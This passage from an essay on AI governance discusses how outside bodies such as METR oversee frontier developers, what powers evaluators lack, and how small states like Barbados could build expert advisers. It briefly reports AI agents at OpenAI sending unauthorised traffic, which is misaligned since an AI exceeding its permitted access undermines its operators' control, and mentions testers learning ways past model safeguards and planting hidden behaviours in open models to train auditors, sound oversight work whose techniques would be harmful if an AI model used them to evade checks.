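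A test of how quickly an outside body is informed should count from the first sign of trouble. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026, but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. An outside body that received the audit on the day OpenAI finished it would still have learned of the traffic two months after the engineers first noticed it.

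**METR's team at Anthropic.** The six METR staff who have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026 make a good current test.

They do well on questions and advisers because they have deep access and are experts themselves. They should also get information sooner than METR did for its October review of the July models. METR's criticism has affected how Anthropic argues in its risk reports, but neither organisation has reported a release that METR changed or stopped.

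The last question shows the arrangement's limits. METR can refuse to endorse a model and publish its reasons, but Anthropic doesn't need the endorsement. Anthropic compares such evaluators to bank supervisors, but *Who Can Say No?* points out that supervisors don't depend on the bank for money, have known steps for raising a concern, and can ultimately order the bank to act. METR takes no cash from Anthropic, so it partly meets the first condition, but it can't order Anthropic to act. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, although METR gets far better information than most people who are consulted.

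A contract could change that without giving METR anything more to inspect. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a short published list of actions that the outside team could halt, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. METR would then have a real say, but Barbados still wouldn't unless it helped choose the team or set the team's instructions.

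### How much expertise is enough

A voter's advisers know enough if they can propose an option that the developer left out, name a missing test, and explain why a result doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. Critics say outsiders cannot do these things. The voter can check in advance by giving the advisers an old risk report with an important test removed, or one with a conclusion that reviewers later rejected, and seeing whether they notice the problem.

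METR is the clearest evidence that people can reach this standard without building a frontier model. Its reviews found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports. However, its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, so some of its expertise came from the industry. A Caribbean institute might have to hire people with similar experience, or send its staff to work alongside them.

Research on expertise also suggests that a person can learn to argue with specialists without being able to do their job. The sociologist Harry Collins spent more than thirty years among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing the research himself. In 2006, he and a physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine specialists tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins. However, the questions did not require mathematics, and few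 governments can wait thirty years for someone to learn a field this way.

NATO's allies also learned to argue about targets, fallout and escalation without learning how to design a bomb, and the Norwegian inspectors in the UK-Norway exercises practised checking a dismantled weapon without learning this either. In AI, the two kinds of knowledge overlap more. Testers learn ways past a model's safeguards that an attacker could use, and fine-tuning a model to bring out a hidden ability is a small part of model-building. Those skills aren't enough to train a frontier model, which also takes computers, data and engineering, but testers should be vetted like other people who handle hazardous knowledge.

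Most of the training needs no secrets. An institute's staff can practise on models that anyone can download, and the institute can plant hidden behaviours in some of these models, as AuditBench did, to see whether staff find them. This would meet much of the demand for local capacity without moving any closed model's weights. The training would still need computers, which are expensive in the countries with the fewest testers, so states that want informed voters may have to pay for them. Access to a closed model would come later, but ENISA's long wait suggests that an institute should start negotiating for it while its staff are still learning.

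A small state doesn't need to cover every subject. Barbados could share an institute with its neighbours and keep two or three advisers in its own ministry to question the institute's work. Those advisers should answer only to Barbados. In Providence, the person who understood land costs worked for the city.
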